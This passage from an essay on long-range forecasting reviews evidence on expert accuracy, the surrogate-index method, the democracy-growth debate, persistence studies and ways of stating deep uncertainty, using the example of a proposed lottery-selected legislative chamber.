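| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
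| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all forecast horizons, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, where lower is better, and everyone else averaged 0.057. Specialists in borders and secession averaged 0.097 on the border questions, slightly worse than the 0.092 of the others. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times faster on the border questions than on the nuclear questions.

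The nuclear specialists exaggerated danger less than the non-specialists did, though specialists might be expected to exaggerate the dangers they study to make their work look important. Events the specialists rated more than 50 percent likely failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. Both groups expected slightly too little change in borders.

Nuclear specialists may have done better because building a bomb depends on engineering, which they understood, and on a few facts about each government. There is no comparable body of knowledge for predicting when a border will change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce most of the nuclear specialists' judgements: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could make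 it stop. One participant wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and it tested a weapon nine years later.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. They had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and identified them by asking people about their own careers. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10 percent, so someone who thought the risk was 4 percent had to answer zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, two of which tested their weapons in the same month. If India had not tested in 1998, Pakistan might not have either, and the specialists would have looked less accurate.

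### Risk adds up

The study also tested whether people understood how risk accumulates. If an event has chance f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20 percent chance every five years becomes 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. A risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century.

Participants raised their probabilities for longer periods, but mostly by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. An advisor who thinks a constitution has a 20 percent chance of failing in five years and a 30 percent chance in 25 should therefore be able to explain why the danger will fade. There may be a good reason, such as a risky transition, but people often stay too close to their first number.

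### Sceptics and optimists

Tetlock and colleagues designed their study to compare two views of foresight. Radical sceptics think that political forecasting beyond a few years is futile. They argue that small accidents change the course of history, that nobody can detect these accidents in time, and that forecasters who seem skilled have been lucky. Moderate optimists, called meliorists in the study, expect some subjects to be predictable and others not, depending on the period and on how well people understand the causes.

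The nuclear specialists did better even when the researchers counted only the three countries that tested weapons as hard cases, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This weakens the sceptics' objection that the nuclear questions were too easy because any attentive newspaper reader could dismiss Brazil and Sweden. Optimists can't easily blame the border results on time pressure, because the nuclear specialists had to rush too. Their better argument is that nuclear engineering is a more developed subject than the study of secession.

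Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists about long-range forecasting bet on results in advance, to stop either side explaining away every result. Researchers can measure the specialists' advantage by dividing the average gap in Brier scores by how much the gap varies between questions. In the paper's example, sceptics might expect an advantage of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. On nuclear questions, the specialists' advantage was 0.40, four standard deviations from the sceptics' bet and just over one from the optimists'. On border questions, the specialists were behind by 0.08, which fits the sceptics' bet better. These bets only illustrate the method, because the researchers chose the numbers after seeing the data.

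The sceptics' most serious argument concerns catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can observe only one history, so we can't tell whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

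The Brier score also adds little penalty for dismissing a catastrophe too confidently. If a war happens, a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.90 and one of 1 percent scores 0.98. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 3.0 for the first forecast and 4.6 for the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for disasters, and it seems a better choice for questions such as whether a democracy will collapse.

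The evidence shows that some people can foresee some political events 25 years ahead, but it gives little reason for optimism about forecasts a century ahead. Tetlock and colleagues drew curves through the scores for 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them. On these projections, border forecasts would become no better than coin tosses soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat a coin toss after 100. But a coin toss was already too easy a benchmark, and a curve through three points can't reveal much about the next 75 years.

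Economic forecasts seem to have a similar limit. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six statistical models on long annual records of ten economic variables. Some very simple models gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that good calibration was possible up to 25 years ahead but not at 50. Even at 25 years, a calibrated range may be too wide to help choose a policy.

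### Can a short record identify a good long-range forecaster?

Optimists hope to use people's records on short-range questions to decide whom to trust about the distant future. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a chance to try this. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) were asked to persuade one another, but they still disagreed at the end. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

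In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the short-range questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was not clearly related to how worried they were about extinction, so the scores didn't show which group to believe about 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the use of track records on long-range questions an open problem.

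Experts can also forecast badly over short periods. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) gave teams of social scientists past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts over a year beginning in 2020. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the combined guesses of the general public or simple statistical models, such as one that repeats the historical mean. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, relied on past data and kept their models simple. The pandemic made the year unusual, but people often design institutions in unusual times.

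### Predicting what an action will change

All the scores so far are for state forecasts. Scoring an effect forecast requires measuring the counterfactual. A randomised trial does this by randomly assigning a treatment, such as a cash grant or extra schooling, and comparing people who got it with people who did not.

For *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The forecasts were of results from seven randomised trials that had measured effects at least five years after the start. Bernard's funding proposal on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, describes the design. Only early results were available, typically from about two years into a trial, so predicting a ten-year result was like forecasting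 eight years ahead, but the researchers could check the forecasts without waiting eight years.

Academics and experienced forecasters both beat the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Experienced forecasters did better than academics on the logarithmic score, which takes account of the whole range of outcomes that someone considers likely. They had no clear advantage when Bernard compared only people's central guesses. In other words, they were better at judging how wrong they might be, though every group was still overconfident. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave some participants, chosen at random, advice on good forecasting or more details about the trial and its setting. They found no evidence that either helped. (Bernard had been 75 percent sure that he could recruit 30 experienced forecasters if he got the money. He got it and fell short, for a Brier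 score of 0.56.)

There is much more evidence on shorter-range forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform invites people to forecast the results of studies before they are released. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts; 66 of the projects had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Still, the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large.

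Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found in five studies with 640 behavioural scientists that they predicted no better, and often worse, than rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect". This can be reconciled with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding, because experts can rank programmes correctly and still overestimate their effects. If two programmes raise school attendance by 1 and 2 percentage points, and an expert predicts 4 and 8, the expert has correctly identified the better programme and the ratio between the effects. But the expert's errors are 3 and 6 points, while someone who always predicts zero is wrong by only 1 and 2.

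Such an expert is useful once somebody corrects the exaggeration. If true effects vary around zero with variance τ², and the forecasts contain random errors with variance σ², the best estimate is

forecast × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When forecast errors have the same variance as the true effects, the advisor should halve the forecast. When the errors have four times the variance of the true effects, the advisor should keep only a fifth of the forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* applies this reasoning to distant effects, for which the estimate shrinks towards zero because errors grow as the horizon lengthens. In the paper's preferred best case, a predicted effect keeps 10 percent of its original value after 561 years, though the paper describes that figure as highly uncertain.

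Averaging forecasts also improves accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope 2016), academic experts predicted how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual ones. Senior professors did no better than junior ones. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as the assumption in the 1990s that Europe's monetary rules would stay fixed.

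People can also be slow to accept bad news about a reform they expect to work. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), researchers asked students, academics and policy practitioners to predict the effects of a field trial, and told some of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the news about the pilot did not change them. Self-declared experts in the area resisted it most. (AI systems may do better at such tasks: Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that their forecasts beat simple benchmarks.)

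### From trials to institutions

Predicting whether a constitution will still be in force in 25 years is a state forecast about something that changes slowly, much like the border questions. An advisor can reasonably start from the base rate, adjust it modestly for the country, and average several independent opinions. "No change" would be a poor default, because if the median lifespan of a constitution is nineteen years and the yearly risk of its ending is constant, about 60 percent of constitutions will end within 25 years.

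The tendency to exaggerate effects probably carries over too, because the people who propose a reform usually believe in it. When the choice is between two institutions, predicting "no effect" means predicting that both will do about equally well. That is a sensible starting point for many technical choices, and the economies of Latin American countries with and without Kemmerer's central banks differed surprisingly little in 1932. But researchers learned from trials of modest programmes to shrink their forecasts, and some institutions have enormous effects. An advisor who shrank every forecast towards zero would have told reformers in 1913 that the number of small American banks hardly mattered. The formula for shrinking forecasts also requires the variance of the true effects, which nobody knows for constitutions.

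The trials also measure only local effects, which Tocqueville distrusted as a guide to what happens when a whole country changes. Researchers choose a trial's measures in advance, but later generations may judge a constitution by things its drafters never considered. Bernard and Schoenegger's participants could at least use early results from the same programme, but still could not reliably beat simple benchmarks over five to ten years.

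Specialist knowledge seems to help most when a few known causes drive the outcome, as with nuclear weapons. By that standard, an economist who explains how a reserve rule will drain money from banks in a slump deserves more trust than one who predicts that the country will be richer in 2100. None of these studies scored a forecast of a constitution's effects over generations. A study that began now would take most of a century, and it would still provide evidence only about the option that the country chose.

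## How slowly evidence about an institution builds up

If nobody can forecast an institution's effects well, a society might adopt it and watch what happens. But if the institution is meant to prevent something rare, such as a banking panic, it takes a very long time to learn whether it works. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose that panics arrive at random at a rate of 0.125 a year, or one every eight years on average. A reform either halves that rate or does nothing, and we begin by thinking both equally likely. The chance of no panic in T years is e^(−rate × T). Over ten years, that chance is 54 percent if the reform works and 29 percent if it does nothing. Ten quiet years therefore favour the reform by only about 1.9 to 1, which raises our probability that it works from 50 to 65 percent. After T years and k panics, the odds that the reform works are

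e^(0.0625T) × (1/2)^k.

| Years since the reform | No panic | One panic | Two panics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 48% | 32% |
| 15 | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| 25 | 83% | 70% | 54% |
| 47 | 95% | 90% | 83% |

Reaching 95 percent confidence that a reform works takes about 47 years without a panic, and even a reform that works has only a 5 percent chance of going that long without one. Each panic cancels the evidence from about 11 quiet years. If the reform works and panics come as often as expected, reaching 95 percent takes about 150 years. A review after ten years would settle very little. By the same arithmetic, the Federal Reserve's first fifteen quiet years would have justified only 72 percent confidence that it worked.

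Larger effects show up sooner, but even if a reform ended panics entirely, it would take about 24 years to reach 95 percent confidence that it had worked. Evidence builds up faster if several countries adopt the same reform, since ten countries provide fifty years of experience in five years. But panics spread across borders, so ten countries provide less evidence than ten independent tests would.

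### Predicting late effects from early ones

Doctors have a similar problem when they want to know whether an operation prolongs life. Bernard, who collected the forecasts of trial results, explained in a talk that doctors measure how the operation affects tumour size, then use older records of how tumour size relates to survival to estimate the operation's effect on survival. Tumour size is a surrogate, an outcome measured early to estimate a later one.

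A social policy usually works through several routes, so a single surrogate is rarely enough. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early outcomes into one prediction. They start with older data that include people's background characteristics X, early outcomes S and late outcome Y, and estimate

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome of people with early outcomes s and background x. They then apply h to everyone in a new trial whose late outcomes are still unknown. If the trial assigned people at random, the estimated long-run effect is

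average h in the treated group − average h in the control group.

Suppose a trial gives cash to parents of young children, and we want to know whether more of the children will finish school. In older data, children who are enrolled at age ten are 40 percentage points more likely to finish than similar children who are not, and each standard deviation of test scores adds 10 percentage points. If the cash raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the estimated effect on the share who finish school is 0.05 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

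The key assumption is that the policy affects the late outcome only through the measured surrogates. If the cash also makes children more confident, and confidence helps them finish school in ways that enrolment and scores miss, the estimate leaves out that effect. The method also fails if something unmeasured, such as a parent's ambition, raises both the early and the late outcomes. The relation between early and late outcomes in the older data must also still hold for the people in the new trial. Athey and colleagues give the example of a website where people who click on honest advertisements tend to buy. Applying that relation to an advertisement designed only to attract clicks would badly overestimate its sales.

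They tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Using only the first six quarters of results, and a relation learned from three other Californian sites, they estimated 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate of 11.7. One quarter of results was not enough for the method, and gave an estimate of only 1.1 points. The method also relied heavily on the key assumption, without which the same six quarters are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

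### A test on nine trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. The researchers hid the late results, estimated them from earlier surveys, and compared the estimates with what the trials had found.

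The average long-run effect in the trials was 0.105 standard deviations. The surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, depending on the statistical technique, so they captured about half of the effect or less. Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes worked. The prediction models also moved everyone's predicted outcomes towards the average, which shrank the gap between people who received a programme and those who did not.

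The shortfall averaged 0.016 for simple programmes, such as deworming pills, and 0.093 for complex ones, such as a package of training and support. With only 16 programmes, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests the method may do worse on something as complex as a constitution. Bernard and colleagues found no clear evidence that the error grew with the time horizon. But in Bernard's earlier test, on a Colombian trial of payments to school students, the method worked over four or five years and did poorly over about ten, and most of its accuracy came from knowing whether students had already enrolled in university.

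Bernard and colleagues say that researchers could treat surrogate estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but the estimates can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that this can happen if people in the older data received further help after their early outcomes improved. The model's estimate then counts the benefits of that later help as part of the effect of the early improvement, and exaggerates what a new programme will do alone. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) illustrates another problem, the "surrogate paradox", with a change that makes customers more active at first but drives more of them away later.

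Anyone judging Kemmerer's central banks early would have run into this problem. Low inflation and foreign loans were sensible surrogates for success in 1927, but no surrogate measured before the slump could have captured the harm the reserve rules did during it. An advisor can still use early outcomes to check one mechanism, such as whether a new central bank actually refuses to lend to the government. Predicting general prosperity from early outcomes would require older data on many similar institutions, and such data hardly exist.

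### Does democracy make countries richer?

Even after late evidence arrives, people can disagree about what it means. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. It estimates that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20 percent higher income per person 25 years later than it would have had otherwise. Economists have argued about this finding ever since, although the data are unusually good for a question about institutions.

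On average, countries' incomes dip shortly before they become democracies, and economies tend to recover from dips whoever governs them. Ignoring the dip can therefore hide an effect of democracy or create a false one, depending on which years a researcher compares. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this by comparing countries with similar recent incomes. They also used the tendency of democracy to spread through a region in waves, which push a country towards democracy for reasons other than its own economy. All their approaches gave broadly similar results. But the working paper summarised in The Living Library's *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* found no such effect. Its researchers asked 165 experts on individual countries why each transition had happened, excluded those that economic turmoil had helped to cause, and found no effect on growth from the rest.

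The 20 percent estimate also depends on a projection far into the future. In the main model, democracy adds about 0.79 percent to income each year, while 3.7 percent of the accumulated gain fades. The gain stops growing when the two balance, at 0.79 / 0.037, or about 21 percent. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, used the same data but let countries adjust at different speeds and respond differently to worldwide trends. They found a slightly larger yearly boost, but the gains faded much faster, at 16 to 35 percent a year. The long-run effect fell to between 4.3 and 5.9 percent, with standard errors of 3 to 3.6, so it might be zero. Their more flexible models estimate more quantities from the same data, which makes the estimates less precise, but all of them were positive.

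Estimates can also depend on a few countries. Acemoglu and colleagues used regional waves to estimate democracy's long-run effect at about 31 percent. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* (2019), Eberhardt removed Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which provided less than 1 percent of the observations, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant. When he used a smaller set of countries with complete records, the estimate rose to almost 180 percent. Eberhardt agrees that democracy helps growth, but *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022) puts the average long-run effect at about 10 percent and finds that it varies between countries. Half of the periods of democracy in his data had lasted 12 years or less, so claims about effects after 25 years rely heavily on extrapolation.

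Counting only the democracies that lasted would bias estimates of democracy's effect on growth. Suppose democracy has no effect, and that of ten new democracies, five happen to grow by 4 percent a year and five not at all. If coups end four of the stagnant ones, the six survivors average 3.3 percent instead of the 2 percent average for all ten. An earlier study had counted only permanent transitions. Acemoglu and colleagues avoided this bias by including democracies that failed, such as Argentina's, which lasted from 1973 to 1976.

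Democracy's effect on growth may also have changed since. In *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, Narita (2025) estimates that democracy slowed growth after 2001, and that having Denmark's level of democracy rather than Mexico's reduced growth by about 2.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. To separate cause from correlation, he used historical facts that influenced which institutions countries have today, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony. Earlier economists had used the same facts to argue that European institutions made countries richer. Perhaps democracy's effect did reverse, which Narita attributes to populism and protectionism. Or perhaps those historical facts affect growth in other ways, since many poor countries began catching up with rich ones around then. Narita reports that adjusting for initial income makes little difference, but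 2.2 points a year is implausibly large when average growth was 3.8 percent.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, point out that most of the evidence for a positive effect comes from studies that sort countries into democracies and non-democracies, which leaves no place for hybrid regimes. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage, but that their growth is less volatile. An advisor could reasonably say that becoming a democracy probably raised incomes somewhat, on average, between 1960 and 2010, but it is much less certain that it would do so for a particular country today.

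### Traces of the distant past

Economists have looked for the effects of institutions that ended centuries ago. Melissa Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, a system under which Spain forced communities in Peru and Bolivia to send workers to the mines from 1573 to 1812. She compared districts on either side of its old boundary and estimated that the *mita* still reduces household consumption by about a quarter. If such results are right, they are evidence about effects over centuries, which no forecaster or trial can provide.

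Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many of these results could be accidents of geography. Neighbouring places resemble each other in ways such as climate, trade and religion, so they are not independent observations. Suppose that sixty countries fall into six regions of ten, and that the correlation between countries in the same region is 0.5. An average over all sixty is then only as informative as an average over about 11 independent countries (60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A researcher who treats the sixty as independent will often find strong relationships even between unrelated things, if both vary smoothly across a map.

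Kelly replaced the historical variable in 27 studies from leading journals with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. These patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known ones were no longer statistically significant.

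Defenders of this research reply that studies like Dell's compare close neighbours, which removes many of the differences between regions. Kelly, however, found that studies with apparently more convincing designs did no better in his tests than simple comparisons. Defenders also point out that controlling for geography can remove a real effect, because past rulers chose where to put their institutions partly by geography, and that a result can lose statistical significance and still be true.

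The evidence on settlers' deaths, which Narita uses, led to a separate dispute about data. David Albouy (2012) objected that the original study, by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, gave 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries. The three replied that their result held up once they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

Neither side has shown whether the past generally matters. Kelly's tests are a good reason to distrust a persistence study that does not check for geographical patterns, and researchers now have more ways to check. For instance, *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) applies its method to Acemoglu and colleagues' democracy data, using other national measures such as schooling and government debt. Selection remains a problem whatever statistical method is used, because researchers are more likely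 to write about an old institution that seems to have had lasting effects than about one that disappeared without any.

### When an institution changes its judges

People who grow up under an institution learn some of their values from it, as Tocqueville believed, and they then use those values to judge it. Their approval therefore may not show that it was the better choice. Suppose a country adopts one of two constitutions, and eighty years later 80 percent of its citizens approve of it. If the country had adopted the other constitution, 80 percent might have approved of that one instead.

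Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after German reunification, people from the formerly communist East wanted more help from the state than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) objected that the two regions already differed before the country was divided, for example in churchgoing and the size of the working class, so communism may not explain the whole gap.

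Approval of an institution can also reflect what people have learned about how well it works. Acemoglu, Nicolás Ajzenman and colleagues (2025), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, used surveys from more than 110 countries. People who had lived longer under democracy supported it more, but almost entirely because of years when it had delivered results such as growth, peace and good public services. If people simply got used to whatever they had, unsuccessful democracies should have gained support too. But citizens may have learned which results to care about by living under democracy.

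An institution can also change who judges it. Only men could vote when Switzerland rejected women's suffrage in 1959, but women would be able to vote on the question today.

An advisor can't remove this problem by choosing the correct values on everyone's behalf, but can report the evidence separately for each standard that people might reasonably use. For democracy, compared with its absence, such a report might look like this:

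| Standard | Evidence | Favours democracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Acemoglu and colleagues find a gain of about 20%; Pesaran and Smith 4–6%, possibly zero; Narita a loss since 2001 | Disputed |
| Steady growth | Democracy Action Lab reports less volatility | Probably |
| Income equality | Narita finds less inequality since 2001 | Yes, on one study |
| Limiting emissions | Narita finds slower growth in carbon dioxide | Yes, on one study |
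| Life satisfaction | Narita finds that it grew more slowly | No, on one study |
| An equal say in government | Follows largely from what democracy is | Yes |

Someone who cares mainly about having an equal say does not need to wait for economists to agree about growth. If one option does better by every standard, the disagreement about values does not affect the choice. Otherwise the advisor can work out how much weight a standard would need to change the choice. Suppose that, on a common scale, option A scores 5 points higher than option B on income and 3 points lower on equality. If income gets weight w and equality gets 1 − w, A is better when 5w > 3(1 − w), that is, when w > 3/8.

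Now suppose that people who grow up under A come to give income a weight of 0.5, while people who grow up under B give it 0.25. Each group will conclude that its ancestors chose correctly, and more data will not settle the disagreement. The advisor should tell the people making the choice that this could happen, and show them how the options compare by their own standards and by any that both future groups would probably share, such as fewer children dying. Writing down today's standards also helps later evaluators tell whether the institution failed to do what its founders wanted or whether people stopped wanting it.

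## How to state deep uncertainty

Suppose a country with a single elected chamber is deciding whether to add a second, made up of 300 adult citizens picked by public lottery. Those picked could decline. Members would serve for two years, with half leaving each year. The new chamber could propose amendments to ordinary bills and delay those bills for up to a year, after which the elected chamber could pass them anyway. It would have no say over the budget.

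The legislature asks an advisor whether the new chamber would make the country's laws better over the next 25 years than they would otherwise be. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lot, but modern experience comes mostly from temporary citizens' assemblies that advise on one question and then disperse, so the advisor has little to go on. The answer could take at least four forms. (The figures are as invented as the chamber.)

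| Form | What the advisor might write |
|---|---|
| Single probability | There is a 50 percent chance that the chamber will improve the laws. |
| Range | The chance is between 32 and 68 percent. |
| Scenarios | The chamber might become a trusted check on governments, lobbyists might capture it, or governments might learn to ignore it. |
| Explicit remainder | Trusted check 36 percent, capture 32 percent, ignored 12 percent, something not listed 20 percent. |

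### What readers do with each form

A single probability is easy to use. If a successful chamber would bring 3 units of benefit and a failed one would do 2 units of harm, the expected benefit of adopting it exceeds the expected harm whenever the chance of success is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40 percent. But the reader can't tell whether "50 percent" is based on a thousand similar cases or on a guess, and may treat the proposal like a coin toss.

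A range shows that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree, but the advisor needs to say which. Many readers will take the midpoint anyway, while supporters and opponents will quote whichever end suits them. Advisors can also abuse ranges to protect themselves, because a range as wide as "between 0 and 100 percent" can't be proved wrong.

Scenarios help people prepare by describing how things might happen. Planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when one of their scenarios resembled the 1973 oil price shock. But when scenarios come without probabilities, readers tend to treat them all as equally likely or choose a favourite. Vivid detail can also mislead readers. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another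 group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one possible cause of a suspension.

Reserving an explicit share of probability, such as 20 percent, for unlisted outcomes shows readers that the list is incomplete. It may also mislead them into thinking someone has measured that share, when it is a guess.

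### Outcomes nobody has listed

The delegates at Philadelphia would have needed to reserve some probability for outcomes they had not foreseen, such as permanent national parties. In principle, an advisor could estimate how much to reserve by checking how often earlier debates missed the outcome that mattered most, but nobody seems to have made that count for constitutions.

We can give the unlisted outcomes a total probability but not a value, and their value can determine whether a proposal is worthwhile. Suppose that the listed outcomes are worth 1 unit on average and have a total probability of 80 percent. If the unlisted outcomes, with the remaining 20 percent, are worth anything from −5 to +5 on average, the proposal is worth between 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

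Economists and philosophers have also asked how to revise probabilities when somebody thinks of a new outcome. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that the outcomes already listed should keep their relative odds. If the advisor realises that parties might recruit members after their terms and turn the chamber into a training ground for politicians, the advisor could give this outcome 10 points from the remainder and leave the others at 36, 32 and 12. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) object that thinking of a new outcome can change the relative odds of the old ones. Members who hope for a party career might vote as the party wishes, so the advisor should perhaps also raise the chance of capture.

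Keeping one chamber has unlisted outcomes too, and one might hope that the unlisted outcomes of the two options cancel out. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Greaves, explains when this hope is reasonable. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which affects which children some of them conceive, and so alters history. Those effects will almost certainly outweigh the good of helping her. But for any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that such effects add nothing to the expected difference between the two acts. Elster uses the three mountain roads to warn against treating possibilities as equally likely, but Greaves thinks it is safe to do so when they are exact mirror images.

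An adviser faces complex cluelessness when there are reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the other act to, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. She thinks any large government policy has the same structure, and the chamber is a good example. Citizens who never face re-election might protect future generations, but voters might no longer know which chamber to blame for a bad law. These arguments are not symmetrical, so an adviser can't appeal to symmetry to justify a probability of 50 percent.

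Greaves is unsure how much this matters. People choosing a degree or a job are in the same position, and most use their judgement without feeling paralysed. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that her distinction fails and the problem is worse than she believes. Either way, an advisor who gives a number for the chamber should print the competing reasons next to it, so readers can weigh them differently.

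### Knight, Keynes and an urn

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight thought that business decisions were often too unusual for anyone to measure the odds, and that profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty. He thought people can still form estimates and have some idea of how reliable those estimates are.

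In the same year, John Maynard Keynes called that second judgement the "weight" of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes him as saying that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases its weight. A 50 percent chance of heads has a lot of weight after a hundred tosses, about half of them heads, but none when the coin's bias is unknown. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes a later passage in which Keynes went further. He wrote that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years and the place of private wealth in a future society, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

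Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that weight can affect people's choices. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, so b > r. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, here 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "not red".

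This suggests that people who hear "50 percent" also want to know what the figure is based on. It doesn't prove that the choices are rational. Some people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments found the pattern less often than researchers had assumed.

### A set of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. Suppose three analysts assess the chamber, using "capture" to mean that parties or lobbyists gain lasting control over how its members vote.

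| Analyst | Chance of capture | Chance of better laws without capture | Chance of better laws with capture | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Second | 40% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 60% | 65% | 10% | 32% |

The first analyst's overall figure is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 percent. If we report only the range from 32 to 68 percent, we leave out the most useful information in the table, which is that the analysts disagree mainly about how likely capture is. All three are fairly optimistic if the chamber avoids capture and pessimistic if it doesn't. A legislature that knew this could ask for stronger protections against lobbying before voting.

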